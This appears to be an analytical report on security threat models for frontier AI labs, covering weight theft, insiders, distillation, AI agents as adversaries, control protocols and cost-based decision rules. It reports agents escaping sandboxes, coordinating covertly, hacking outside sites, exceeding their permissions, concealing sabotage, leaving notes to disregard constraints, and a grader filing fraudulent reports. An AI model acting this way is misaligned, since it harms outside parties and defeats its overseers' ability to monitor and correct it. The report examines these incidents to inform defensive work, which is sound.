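Anthropic's reports explicitly exclude states that target the company specifically from the attackers it claims to stop, and say that defending against them would require more than it has achieved, so there is little to dispute about states. Anthropic also does not claim to stop employees who have access to the weights, which SL3 requires it to do. The disagreement can only be about gangs and other staff. A test with inside access could settle it, and Anthropic could arrange one.

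Both companies appear to take state attackers more seriously than a promise limited to criminals would suggest. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how they are trying to counter foreign spies, including OpenAI's reported recruitment from the CIA. These efforts fall well short of a promise to stop state attackers. The chief executive of Strider, an intelligence company, said that large technology companies are targeted "in the same way" as countries.

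### Incidents that bypassed the weights

Several incidents in 2026 involved attackers far less capable than an intelligence service. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it. According to ai.rud.is, nobody reached the weights or customers' data. The controls protecting the weights may have worked, but the contractors could use the model without stealing its weights.

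A larger gap arose without any attack. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate the model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to Claude without these filters. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's weapons threat model. The fault also prevented Anthropic from recording what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

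This gap began in the month that Anthropic activated ASL-3, and the company had not noticed it when it published its February report. The threat model left out 50,000 people using an unfiltered model, so readers of the report could not take them into account, although they could see that states were excluded and allow for that.

*AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reported in September 2026 that participants in a bug-hunting programme had used Anthropic's model, Claude, to break into OpenAI's ChatGPT. Companies run such programmes to have friendly hackers find flaws before attackers do, so the break-in is partly a sign that the system works. Breaking into ChatGPT is also different from copying its weights. But the hackers used an AI model that a rival company sells, which is much easier to obtain than the resources of a state.

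Competitors can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in. In *distillation*, a developer collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reported that in September Anthropic accused several Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. Even perfect protection for the weights would not prevent this, because the copier doesn't need access to them. The copy is usually imperfect and may lack the original's safeguards.

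Anthropic treats distillation as a separate threat with its own test. In the August report, it counts an attack as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more conversations and uses them to make a model measurably better at coding, hacking or biology. When Anthropic tested its defences by training models on real conversations, the defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them, and as of July they applied only to Fable 5. A state that Anthropic's weight security isn't meant to stop may therefore find it easier to pose as a customer than to steal the weights, at least until these defences improve.

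### An honest limit or a convenient one

There is a good case for companies publishing which attackers they don't defend against. If a company says "We protect our weights against criminal gangs", a single theft by such a gang would prove it wrong, whereas nobody can test a promise that names no attacker. Governments and customers also learn from the exclusions which risks remain. A company that names no attacker may be just as exposed to states as Anthropic is.

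A company may define the threat to fit the defences it already has. The timing of the May 2025 change supports this suspicion, since Anthropic narrowed the standard just before applying it. Its published reasons have also shifted from the level of danger to the limits of its defences. In 2025 it wrote that the models' capabilities "do not warrant protection against either group" of insiders. By February 2026 it was saying that it excluded sophisticated insiders and states because "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

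The shift resembles the mixture of reasons that GAO criticised at the NRC. If a company excludes an attacker because theft would do little harm, the exclusion should end when a more capable model makes theft more harmful, but if it does so because its defences are inadequate, the danger is already present. Anthropic's later wording is more candid, but the company is still running models that, by its own account, a determined state could probably steal.

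Neither explanation proves bad faith. Anthropic could have believed in 2025 that insiders mattered little and also known that it could not stop them. Thezvi expects frontier companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model is obviously dangerous without crossing one. On that view, the written threat is only a rough guide to what a company will do, and the judgement of the company's staff matters more. Relying on their judgement may work while it is good, but it gives up the main advantage of writing the threat down in advance, which is that people under pressure to release a model cannot easily redefine it.

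A company could remove much of the doubt by stating, for each attacker it excludes, whether it does so because the danger is low or because its defences are inadequate, and which model capability would end the exclusion. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry come close to doing this for state attackers, since they link particular capabilities to roughly SL4, but its plan for itself makes no such link.

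## How can the threat be specified when the AI system may be the adversary?

A developer can measure what its AI system can do and decide what the system can access, but it has to assume what the system will try to do. For a system with access to anything important, the most defensible approach is to assume the worst intent that its measured abilities would allow, with a margin for abilities the tests missed. In most of the incidents reported in 2026, AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, went too far to finish a task. Few incidents showed any sign of an agent trying to harm its developer. The same barriers would have limited the damage in both kinds of incident, although some cheaper remedies work only on an agent that is not hostile.

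### An insider that the developer builds

Like the bribed employee, an AI agent has a valid login, but a company has more control over the agent. It can set every permission, record every action and run the same model thousands of times in invented situations.

The threat from a model is harder to specify than the threat from an employee in one respect: an employee's abilities change slowly, while a new version of a model may be able to do things the last one could not. Shah and colleagues deal with this by assuming that abilities will not jump suddenly without a large increase in inputs such as computing power. Safeguards then have to cover what models could plausibly do over the next few increases in scale, and the new risks from superintelligence are left to later work. If the assumption is wrong, a threat statement could be out of date as soon as training ends.

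Copies of one model may also fail together. Suppose two employees must approve a sensitive change, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being dishonest. If they are independent, the chance that both are dishonest is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose two copies of one model replace the employees, and there is a 1 per cent chance that training gave the model a tendency to sabotage such changes. Both copies would share that tendency, so the chance that both have it is 1 in 100.

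Copies can also combine their abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents broke out of a testing environment in July and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave one another messages, shared their discoveries and divided up the work. OpenAI concluded that this made them far more capable than any one agent might have been alone. But some agents read the messages, recognised the activity as hacking and refused to join in, so assuming that every copy will act the same way is a cautious simplification.

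A model's intentions are the hardest part of the threat to specify. Intelligence services learn what a group wants from informants, intercepted messages and past attacks. A developer can read a model's written reasoning and watch its behaviour in simulations, but the model may recognise a simulation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that its model had considered whether it was in a simulation in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behaviour tests. The share was higher in tests of resistance to shutdown. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* adds that short tests may miss behaviour that appears only over long tasks. OpenAI's Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, accepts that some failures will emerge only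 once people use a model.

### What the threat statement needs

| Field | What to write down | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | What the model can do with good tools and plenty of time, plus a margin | Testing it for an hour, then running it for a week |
| Access and permissions | Every system and password it can reach, and whatever those systems can reach | Overlooking an indirect connection |
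| Assumed intent | The aims that the safeguards must withstand | Treating a clean test as proof of good intent |
| Number of copies | How many run at once, for how long, and what they share | Planning for one agent at a time |
| Harm to be prevented | Losses to the company and to outsiders | Listing only catastrophes |

The time limit matters because the agents behind most of the July incident used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. If a developer allows less reasoning in testing than it later permits, it is testing a weaker adversary than the one it may face.

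Measuring an AI system's capabilities is itself risky. OpenAI's agents escaped from tests of how well they could hack, so the company needed strong containment before it had the results. The threat statement for such a test should assume more ability than the previous version of the system showed, much as a laboratory treats an unknown sample as infectious.

The last field determines which incidents count. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) defines "sabotage risk" as the risk of a model acting autonomously in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excludes cases in which people's deliberate harmful actions play a central role. This scope is clear for one kind of danger, but it would usually exclude an agent that steals someone else's password to finish an assigned task.

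### Three assumptions about intent

The option that takes the least work is to plan only for the intent that tests have observed. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested 12 models in a simulated AI company. In each of 20 runs, a model could interfere with an experiment that it had already objected to in the story. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11, and Kimi K2.6 hid its interference in one. The other ten models never interfered secretly, but all of them sometimes changed or stopped the work without permission and told the team.

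Twenty clean test runs are weak evidence of good intent. A model that secretly sabotages 14 per cent of its runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of producing twenty clean ones. Ruling out a sabotage rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean runs, and even that would help only if the model behaved the same way outside the tests.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that produced failures, and they warn against using their results to rank models. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* attributes sabotage by earlier Gemini models largely to role-playing and excessive pursuit of a goal. Evaluators can study rare behaviour by starting a test with a sabotage attempt already under way and seeing whether the model continues it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has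 used this method on several Claude models.

A developer can instead assume that the model will try to do the most harm its measured capabilities allow. This approach is closest to a design basis threat, because the designer assumes that the attack will come and asks only whether the safeguards would stop it. The developer then needs to assess the model's abilities rather than its motives, and testers can examine those abilities by telling a model to attack a copy of the system.

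*Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, tests whether a model can reason about its situation and about how to get around oversight. A model too weak to pass very likely could not deceive its developer, so the developer does not need to know whether it would try. This argument no longer holds once a later version passes.

This assumption subjects a well-behaved model to restrictions designed for a hostile one, with less access and more checking. It can also be too weak if the tests underestimate the model's abilities, perhaps because the model deliberately performed badly.

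The third possibility is to assume unlimited capability. Barnett and Scher come close to this for future systems in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects AI to greatly surpass people in every strategically important activity, and they see no robust way to control such systems. They therefore favour an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development, possibly lasting decades, over any particular safeguard.

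No sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) would be secure enough under this assumption, so a company that applied it to today's models would run none of them and lose all the benefits. The assumption greatly overestimates a system whose limits the company can measure, but it is the only one of the three that would be adequate for a system whose abilities went far beyond what the tests could detect.

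### A coding agent with and without network access

Suppose a company runs 200 copies of a coding agent, each of which makes 50 changes to the company's software a day. Its threat statement could be:

> We protect our software, our passwords and other people's computers against 200 copies of this model working together for a week. Each copy can edit one project and run programs on its own machine. We assume the copies can find unknown flaws in common software, which is slightly more than our tests have shown, and will do the worst their abilities and access allow. We accept the risk from abilities far beyond those we have measured.

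The measures depend on the network as well as on the assumed intent:

| Assumed intent | Without network access | With network access |
|---|---|---|
| What tests have observed: occasional overreach, no sabotage | Automated tests, backups and ordinary code review | Also a list of permitted websites and limits on spending |
| Worst intent within measured capability | Independent review of sensitive changes, and no access to the monitoring system | Also immediate blocking of dangerous actions, and no passwords or secrets on the agent's machine |
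| Unlimited capability | Do not run the agent | Do not run the agent |

Suppose one task in 10,000 leads to a serious attempt to exceed the agent's permissions. At 10,000 changes a day, that is one attempt a day. If the agent has no network access, the damage should stay inside one project, and the company can restore it from a backup. If the agent has network access, a monitor that blocks 95 per cent of attempts would still let through about 18 a year. Those attempts could include a break-in at another company, which a backup can't undo.

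Removing the network doesn't make the agent safe, because a hostile agent could still hide a flaw in code that the company later uses. If a person took 15 minutes to check each change, all of them would take 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 full-time reviewers. If only 2 per cent of the changes affect sensitive code, six or seven reviewers could check those. The company would have to accept more risk in the rest, or use another AI model to check them.

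The agent is also less useful without a network, because it cannot look up a manual or download a tool. The company could give those tasks to a second agent that can use the Internet but cannot reach the company's software or secrets. Someone would still need to check what passes between the two agents, but neither could both read the secrets and send them out on its own.

### Isolation has several dimensions

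"No network access" is less precise than it sounds. Many of OpenAI's test environments were supposed to have no Internet connection, but they could reach an internal service for installing software. That service could reach the Internet, and the agents got out through it.

A developer can describe an agent's isolation by rating its tools, the separation between the agent and its host computer, and the networks it can reach. An illustrative scheme might look like this:

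| Dimension | Loose | Intermediate | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Any program, with an employee's passwords | Any program, without passwords | A short list of permitted actions |
| Host | An employee's computer | A virtual machine on a shared server | A dedicated machine, wiped after each task |
| Network | Open Internet | A few approved services | No connection, direct or indirect |

These ratings work somewhat like biosafety levels, but combining them into one number would hide what each one protects. Strict host isolation with an open network protects the company's server but leaves everyone else exposed, while loose host isolation with no network protects everyone else but leaves the server exposed. The company should also test the ratings. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents still found flaws that nobody knew about.

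### What the 2026 incidents would have added

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The cases occurred between January and 6 October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

In one June case, a "highly persistent" model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Both models questioned in their written reasoning whether they should do this, then went ahead. In the October case, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. A threat statement that covers only the working agent, and not the AI checking it, would therefore be incomplete.

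*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes behaviour that looks more like defiance. During training, one model left itself notes on 27 occasions to disregard its normal constraints and not be subservient to people. Another left notes about concealing its mistakes. The notes don't show that either model had a lasting plan, but they make it harder to assume that agents will at least be open about what they do.

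OpenAI's disclosures are voluntary, so the 19 cases can't be used to estimate how often such incidents occur. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that by 26 September the company had warned more than 100 organisations about activity by its agents. Outside researchers also found undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, according to Nolan's *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (2026).

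To cover cases like these, a threat statement would have to include harm to outsiders that falls far short of a catastrophe, and specify how quickly the company must notice it. Forlini reported that OpenAI did not learn of at least three of the June incidents until August or September, which is too long for a victim to wait.

According to OpenAI, agents also gained full administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters during the July incident. An agent with that much control might be able to weaken the monitoring, either deliberately or because it misread an instruction. Any threat statement should include the loss of monitoring, deliberate or not, because the company relies on monitoring to detect other threats.

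Google's experience with Gemini 4 Argon shows how much the choice of test matters. Dragan and Popa (October 2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. A developer that planned only for observed sabotage might have concluded that Argon needed few restrictions.

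A month later, the safety research company Trajectory Labs published a very different test. It told about 40 Argon agents never to stop and asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. The agents attacked the real website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the problems. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages to a contact channel that Epoch AI had set up for them, and some of the messages impersonated its staff. After the testers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents went back to the real one, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report.

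The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Google had tested whether the model would undermine its developer's safeguards, and Trajectory Labs tested how far it would go to complete an impossible task. The instruction never to stop was extreme, so the second test does not show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour, but it is evidence that finding no sabotage in a test is a poor reason to leave attacks on outsiders out of the threat statement.

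### Does mistaken persistence need the same safeguards?

Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm, from "mistakes", in which it does so unknowingly. Many of the 2026 incidents count as misalignment even though the agents were only trying to finish a task. During the July incident, one agent acknowledged in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, but treated finding the answer as more important.

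The goal was often trivial. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but carried on because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade it. The break-in did not improve their scores.

Lynch and colleagues argue that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and acts anyway. The ratings below are inferences from how each safeguard works, and hostile intent is a separate case.

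| Safeguard | Agent misses the harm | Agent knowingly overreaches to finish a task | Agent works against its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear limits and permission to give up | Some use | Very useful | Little use |
| Restricted network and passwords | Useful | Central | Central |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Little use | Useful | Unreliable, because the agent may conceal its plans |
| Independent checks on the work | Central | Useful | Central |
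| Monitoring that the agent cannot change | Some use | Useful | Central |

OpenAI's follow-up tests support the first row. Using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. OpenAI already had these safeguards but had not applied them to its internal tests. However, a hostile agent might follow the instructions until it had a good opportunity, so the same result would be much less reassuring if the threat were hostile intent.

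OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because the company had improved the monitor using lessons from the incident. An alert also has to reach someone who acts on it. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents leaving messages and getting onto the Internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not understand how significant this was.

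A network barrier has to withstand an attempt whatever the agent's motive. A persistent agent may test a barrier more thoroughly than a hostile agent would, since it can keep trying openly for days. The Argon agents averaged more than three requests a second. A hostile agent might try once, when it is most likely to succeed. The threat statement should therefore cover both repeated attempts and a single well-timed one.

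Control protocols guard against an AI system that may be hostile. They limit what the system can reach, have people or other AI systems review its work, and stop it when something looks wrong. Many of the same measures protect against thieves and persistent agents, so a company that never encounters a hostile model would still benefit from them. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that most of the events Google flagged in a million coding tasks resulted from misunderstanding or overeagerness.

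Those proportions are a good reason to start with clear instructions and a safe way for the agent to give up, which are easy to provide and address the most common failures. But they don't justify stopping there, because hostile behaviour could be both rarer and harder to flag. A company can reserve the more demanding safeguards against hostile intent for agents that can reach model weights, training code, the monitoring system or other people's computers, where one successful attack could do lasting harm. An agent that edits a single project on a properly isolated machine needs less protection.

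Waiting for an incident is also expensive. OpenAI paused some training after July to strengthen its security, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company called the cost and delay significant but published no figure, so outsiders cannot compare that cost with the cost of stricter isolation from the start.

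## When is it reasonable to defend against more than the stated threat?

Defending against more than the stated threat is reasonable when the extra protection adds little expense or work, and often when a failure would be permanent. Strong encryption takes hardly more computing power than weak encryption, so cryptographers seldom adjust it to a particular attacker. Guards, staff vetting and isolated networks get much more expensive with each increase in protection, so a company still has to decide how strong an attacker these measures should stop.

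### The case for maximal caution

A threat statement can cover only what its authors know or can imagine. RAND assumes attackers have methods that security experts haven't discovered, and it collected many examples of states using a new kind of attack years or decades before anyone else found it. Most intrusions by sophisticated, persistent attackers last for years before anyone notices, so a company that has found no intruder on its network has only weak evidence that none is there.

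Known attacks are also a biased sample, since most of the strongest states' operations never become public. Even so, RAND lists severe breaches at Google, Microsoft, several US intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme, all of which had invested heavily in security. It also cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

Estimates based on the price of an attack are also too low, because they leave out tools the attacker already owns. At $500,000 for each new way to break into a web browser, the $10 million budget of a standard state operation would pay for only 20, but a state that already owns such tools can spend the money on something else.

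Attackers can read a threat statement. If a plant announces that its guards can stop five people, a sensible group will send six. The NRC keeps its number secret for this reason, but the number can leak, and an attacker who studies the defences may work out which attacks they don't cover.

Finally, a company can relax protection that turns out to be excessive, as the CDC did for laboratory work with SARS-CoV-2, but it cannot recover stolen model weights. If it waits for proof that its threat statement was too weak, it may not get that proof until the weights have been stolen.

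These are good reasons to expect the real threat to be worse than the stated one, and RAND accepts that its own assessments may be too low. But the reasons don't show how much worse, so a company can't use them to decide when to stop adding barriers.

### Removing assumptions instead of adding locks

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers another argument for caution. A programmer with "ordinary paranoia" imagines attacks and blocks them. The deeper skill is to find the assumptions a defence depends on and redesign the system so that it no longer needs them.

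Yudkowsky's main example is a computer that has to check passwords. A programmer could encrypt the password file and hide the key, or even hide seven keys in seven places. But a flaw that lets an attacker read the whole disk would expose all seven, so the keys would fail together, like security layers that share an operating system.

The standard protection against theft of a password file is to store a "hash" of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled version that is easy to calculate from the password but infeasible to reverse. At login, the computer scrambles what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who steals the file still has to guess the passwords, but weak ones may be guessable, so Yudkowsky would add further defences.

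He also explains why rare faults matter more when there is an attacker. Suppose a program accepts messages of 1,000 bytes. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible messages, and perhaps 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. If the program received a billion random messages a second, it would not receive one of these before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may be able to construct one.

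Yudkowsky applies the same thinking to AI. A developer should make the system stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person to approve more, rather than rely on guessing how fast it might improve itself. This would be safe at any speed as long as the stop works.

Yudkowsky recommends one simple main defence that should hold by itself, with a few fallbacks, rather than making everything as strong as possible. He thinks a professional would quickly break twenty amateur ciphers stacked together. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to his dialogue, suggests that ordinary care and well-tested software may be enough for a simple system. The deeper skill matters most for systems so new that nobody has established good practice for them, and a laboratory trying to contain a highly capable AI system is in that position.

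The approach only partly works for model weights. Hashing works because the computer only has to recognise a password, but a company needs the weights themselves to run its model, so it can't replace them with something useless to a thief. It can still delete spare copies and remove network connections. RAND gives similar advice for SL3, whose main theme is reducing the number of places an attacker can reach.

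### The case against exotic threats

In the satirical essay *This World of Ours*, James Mickens (2014), then a researcher at Microsoft, takes the opposite view. He divides all attackers into "Mossad or not-Mossad", after the Israeli intelligence service. He argues that a good password and a habit of ignoring suspicious emails will probably be enough against attackers other than Mossad. Nothing will help against Mossad, because it would bypass the encryption, for instance by swapping the target's phone for a deadly replica.

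Mickens complains that researchers study exotic attacks, such as taking over a pacemaker by remote control, when most people still have no easy way to create strong passwords they can remember. He also expects people to work around security measures that are too burdensome. He predicts that if programmers had to label every piece of data by its sensitivity, he would give everything the same label so that his program would run and he could go home.

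James Mickens is right that exotic measures shouldn't displace basic ones, but his two categories, Mossad and not-Mossad, leave out most of the attackers an AI company faces. A good password does not stop a dishonest employee, and a ten-person gang is less capable than Mossad but can still do harm. States also have limited capacity. RAND notes that even the most advanced states rarely run top-priority operations, so a defence that only such an operation could beat would stop most of a state's possible attempts.

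### Why cryptographers can afford a very strong adversary

A cipher scrambles data with a secret key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) calculates how long this would take attackers with different budgets. The table shows average times using 1996 technology. Most are from the paper, and the rest come from doubling the time for each extra bit.

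| Attacker's budget | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | 75-bit key | 90-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 12 minutes | 1.5 years | 800,000 years | 26 billion years |
| $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 6 years | 200,000 years |
| $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 70 days | 6,000 years |

Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits to protect against the best-funded attackers of the time. They expected computing power to double every 18 months, so keeping data safe for 20 years would take about 14 more bits, and they recommended a minimum of 90. Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than with a 40-bit key, but it multiplies the attacker's work by about 300 trillion trillion. The researchers therefore saw little reason to use weaker encryption for less sensitive data.

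Cryptographers still specified an attacker, with a budget and a deadline. They could afford to be generous because a large overestimate cost almost nothing.

Cryptographers disagree about how large a safety margin to use. Many ciphers scramble the data in repeated rounds, and every round takes time. *Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2019) argued that designers sensibly start with many rounds, but that standards bodies rarely reduce the number even after years of failed attacks. It proposed cutting the cipher ChaCha20 from 20 rounds to eight, which would make it 2.5 times faster. In 2009, the security expert Bruce Schneier had recommended using two or three times as many rounds as anyone could break.

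*6 years after too much crypto* (Aumasson, 2025) reported no published attack on the eight-round version of ChaCha20, though the cipher's designer, Daniel J. Bernstein, considers that version too risky. The evidence partly supports both of them. Over six years, the work needed to attack six rounds fell from about 2¹²⁷ operations to 2⁵⁷, which a small group of graphics processors could do. The attack is still impractical because it also needs more than two billion gigabytes of the cipher's output. Two extra rounds were enough to withstand this progress, but some data has to stay secret for much longer than six years.

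Strong encryption protects only the encrypted data. Aumasson points out that exploiting a flaw in the device is usually easier than breaking a modern cipher. Longer keys do not help a company if anyone with a stolen password can get the model weights from its server.

### Why guards, vetting and isolation are different

Lengthening a key from 75 to 90 bits multiplies the attacker's work by about 33,000 and adds almost no work for the defender. But a plant that doubles its guards roughly doubles what it spends on them, and attackers may cancel the benefit by bringing more people.

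Stricter vetting can reject many more honest applicants. Suppose 1,000 honest people and one spy apply for jobs. A basic check catches the spy 80 per cent of the time and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the honest applicants, or 50 people. A stricter check catches the spy 90 per cent of the time but wrongly rejects 200 honest people. The stricter check halves the chance that the spy gets through, but it also turns away 150 more honest applicants.

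The biggest drawback of isolating a model is the work it prevents. A company can filter a model's connections and still serve customers, but it loses that business if it cuts the last connection. Making measures like these as strong as possible would mean closing the laboratory, so a company needs some way to decide when they are strong enough.

### A decision with and without a probability

Suppose the theft of a model would cost 1,000 units of money. Basic protection costs 5 and fails against a strong attacker 90 per cent of the time. Strong protection costs 30 and fails against the same attacker 30 per cent of the time. The table adds the expected loss to the price of protection, so basic protection costs 5 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 905 if a strong attack comes. "Regret" is how much more an option costs than the best option in the same situation.

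| Option | Cost with no strong attack | Cost with a strong attack | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic protection | 5 | 905 | 575 |
| Strong protection | 30 | 330 | 25 |

A company that wants the lowest expected cost has to estimate *p*, the probability of a strong attack:

> Basic: 5 + 900*p*
>
> Strong: 30 + 300*p*

The two are equal when *p* is 25/600, or about 4.2 per cent. Above that, the company should buy strong protection.

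If the company followed a rule called minimax regret, it would choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the extra cost compared with the best choice in hindsight. It would buy strong protection however unlikely an attack was, because needless protection wastes at most 25, while inadequate protection can cost an extra 575. Unlike expected cost, the rule ignores how likely each mistake is. If the chance of an attack were one in a million, the company would still spend an extra 25 to avoid an expected loss of 0.0006.

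The usual objection to expected cost is that nobody knows *p*. The company only needs to know whether *p* is above or below 4.2 per cent, but the range it can justify might be 1 to 10 per cent. It could decide by assuming 3 per cent, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

Minimax regret avoids that problem but has others. Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, traces one objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff, who argued in 1954 that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the company can also buy maximum protection, which costs 150 and fails against a strong attacker 5 per cent of the time. The last row of the next table adds an extreme attacker, who defeats basic protection every time, strong protection 95 per cent of the time and maximum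 protection half the time.

| What the company compares | Basic: largest regret | Strong: largest regret | Maximum: largest regret | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and maximum only | Not considered | 130 | 120 | Maximum |
| All three options | 705 | 130 | 145 | Strong |
| All three, with the extreme attacker | 705 | 330 | 145 | Maximum |

Adding basic protection to the list of options changes the choice from maximum to strong, even though basic protection is by far the worst of the three under this rule. A security chief who wanted maximum protection could get it by leaving the basic option out of the proposal. Anderson and Zachary (2022) warn in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that companies competing for public projects could exploit the rule in a similar way.

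Including the extreme attacker changes the choice back, however unlikely that attacker is. Anderson and Zachary point out that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities may instead make an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios. A company using minimax regret therefore still needs a threat statement, because it has to decide which attackers to include.

Minimax regret is at least more sensible than choosing the option with the lowest cost in the worst case. Suppose the worst case is an attacker who can defeat any protection. The company would lose 1,005 with basic protection and 1,030 with strong protection, so it would choose basic protection and leave itself exposed to weaker attackers. Leonard Savage, who proposed minimax regret, called the worst-case rule "ultra-pessimistic". He later showed that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had assigned probabilities,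 though Manski notes that other economists questioned whether people do or should choose that way.

Anderson and Zachary also describe a compromise: planners set a range of probabilities and compare the highest expected cost of each option within that range. For a range of 1 to 10 per cent, the highest expected cost is 95 with basic protection and 60 with strong protection, so the company buys strong protection. For a range of 0.1 to 3 per cent, the figures are 32 and 39, so it buys basic protection. This seems the best of these rules for model weights, because a company can use what it knows about likelihood without claiming to know the exact probability.

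### Between the stated threat and the strongest protection

A company can add a safety margin, as cryptographers did with their 14 extra bits. If its threat statement describes an attacker with $10 million, it might build for one with $20 million, or prepare stronger protection that it can activate later. A margin can only be measured from a stated threat. It also covers only stronger versions of that threat, so planning for twice the budget may not help against a method that nobody listed. The company should record the margin separately from the threat and review it, since *Too Much Crypto explained* reasonably argues that each further large margin should need its own justification.

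Safeguard layers that don't fail together offer some protection against unknown attack methods. Engineers can look for what the layers share without knowing who might attack, but they still need a stated threat to decide how many layers to build.

A company can also plan for a beyond-design-basis attack, which is one by an adversary stronger than its protection is designed to defeat. US nuclear plants do this for attacks from the air. RAND considers it important to plan for the aftermath of a theft, although its report on model weights does not cover such planning. An AI company could decide in advance whom to warn, which passwords to replace and how to help others defend against the stolen model.

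Suppose such a plan costs 2 and reduces the loss from a theft from 1,000 to 900. With basic protection, it saves an expected 90 for each strong attack, so it is worth buying if the chance of a strong attack is above about 2 per cent. With strong protection, it saves an expected 30, and the threshold rises to about 7 per cent. Someone has to state a threat to define what lies beyond it, but the plan applies once a theft has happened, however the thief got in.

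The position that depends least on a stated threat is that every company owes its customers and the public a baseline of security. The baseline would include prompt software updates, hardware login keys, a record of every copy of the weights, and working alarms, which Y-12 did not have. Almost any attacker will exploit a gap in these measures, so a company should fix gaps without waiting for a threat assessment. But it needs a stated threat to test whether a measure can be removed from the baseline, as researchers tested forced password changes.

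## Who should set the threat, and when should it be revised?

The division of labour in nuclear security would probably suit AI as well. The government would describe the weakest adversary that a company may plan for, and each company would design protection for its own systems. No American or European AI law yet works this way. Whoever writes the description will have to revise it often, because new AI models let the same attacker do more with the same money.

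### Why a company may choose too weak a threat

A company will probably describe a weaker adversary than the one it faces, because it bears only part of the harm from a theft and lacks the secret intelligence that governments have about the strongest attackers.

Competition makes this worse. Suppose better security would delay every company's next model by three months. A company that waits alone loses $2 billion in sales to its competitors, but if they all wait, each loses only $200 million. If the security saves each company $500 million in expected losses from theft, none will adopt it alone, but all would gain from a rule that required it of everyone. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) make the same argument without the numbers in a RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They think companies will invest more in security if they trust that competitors have to meet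 the same standard.

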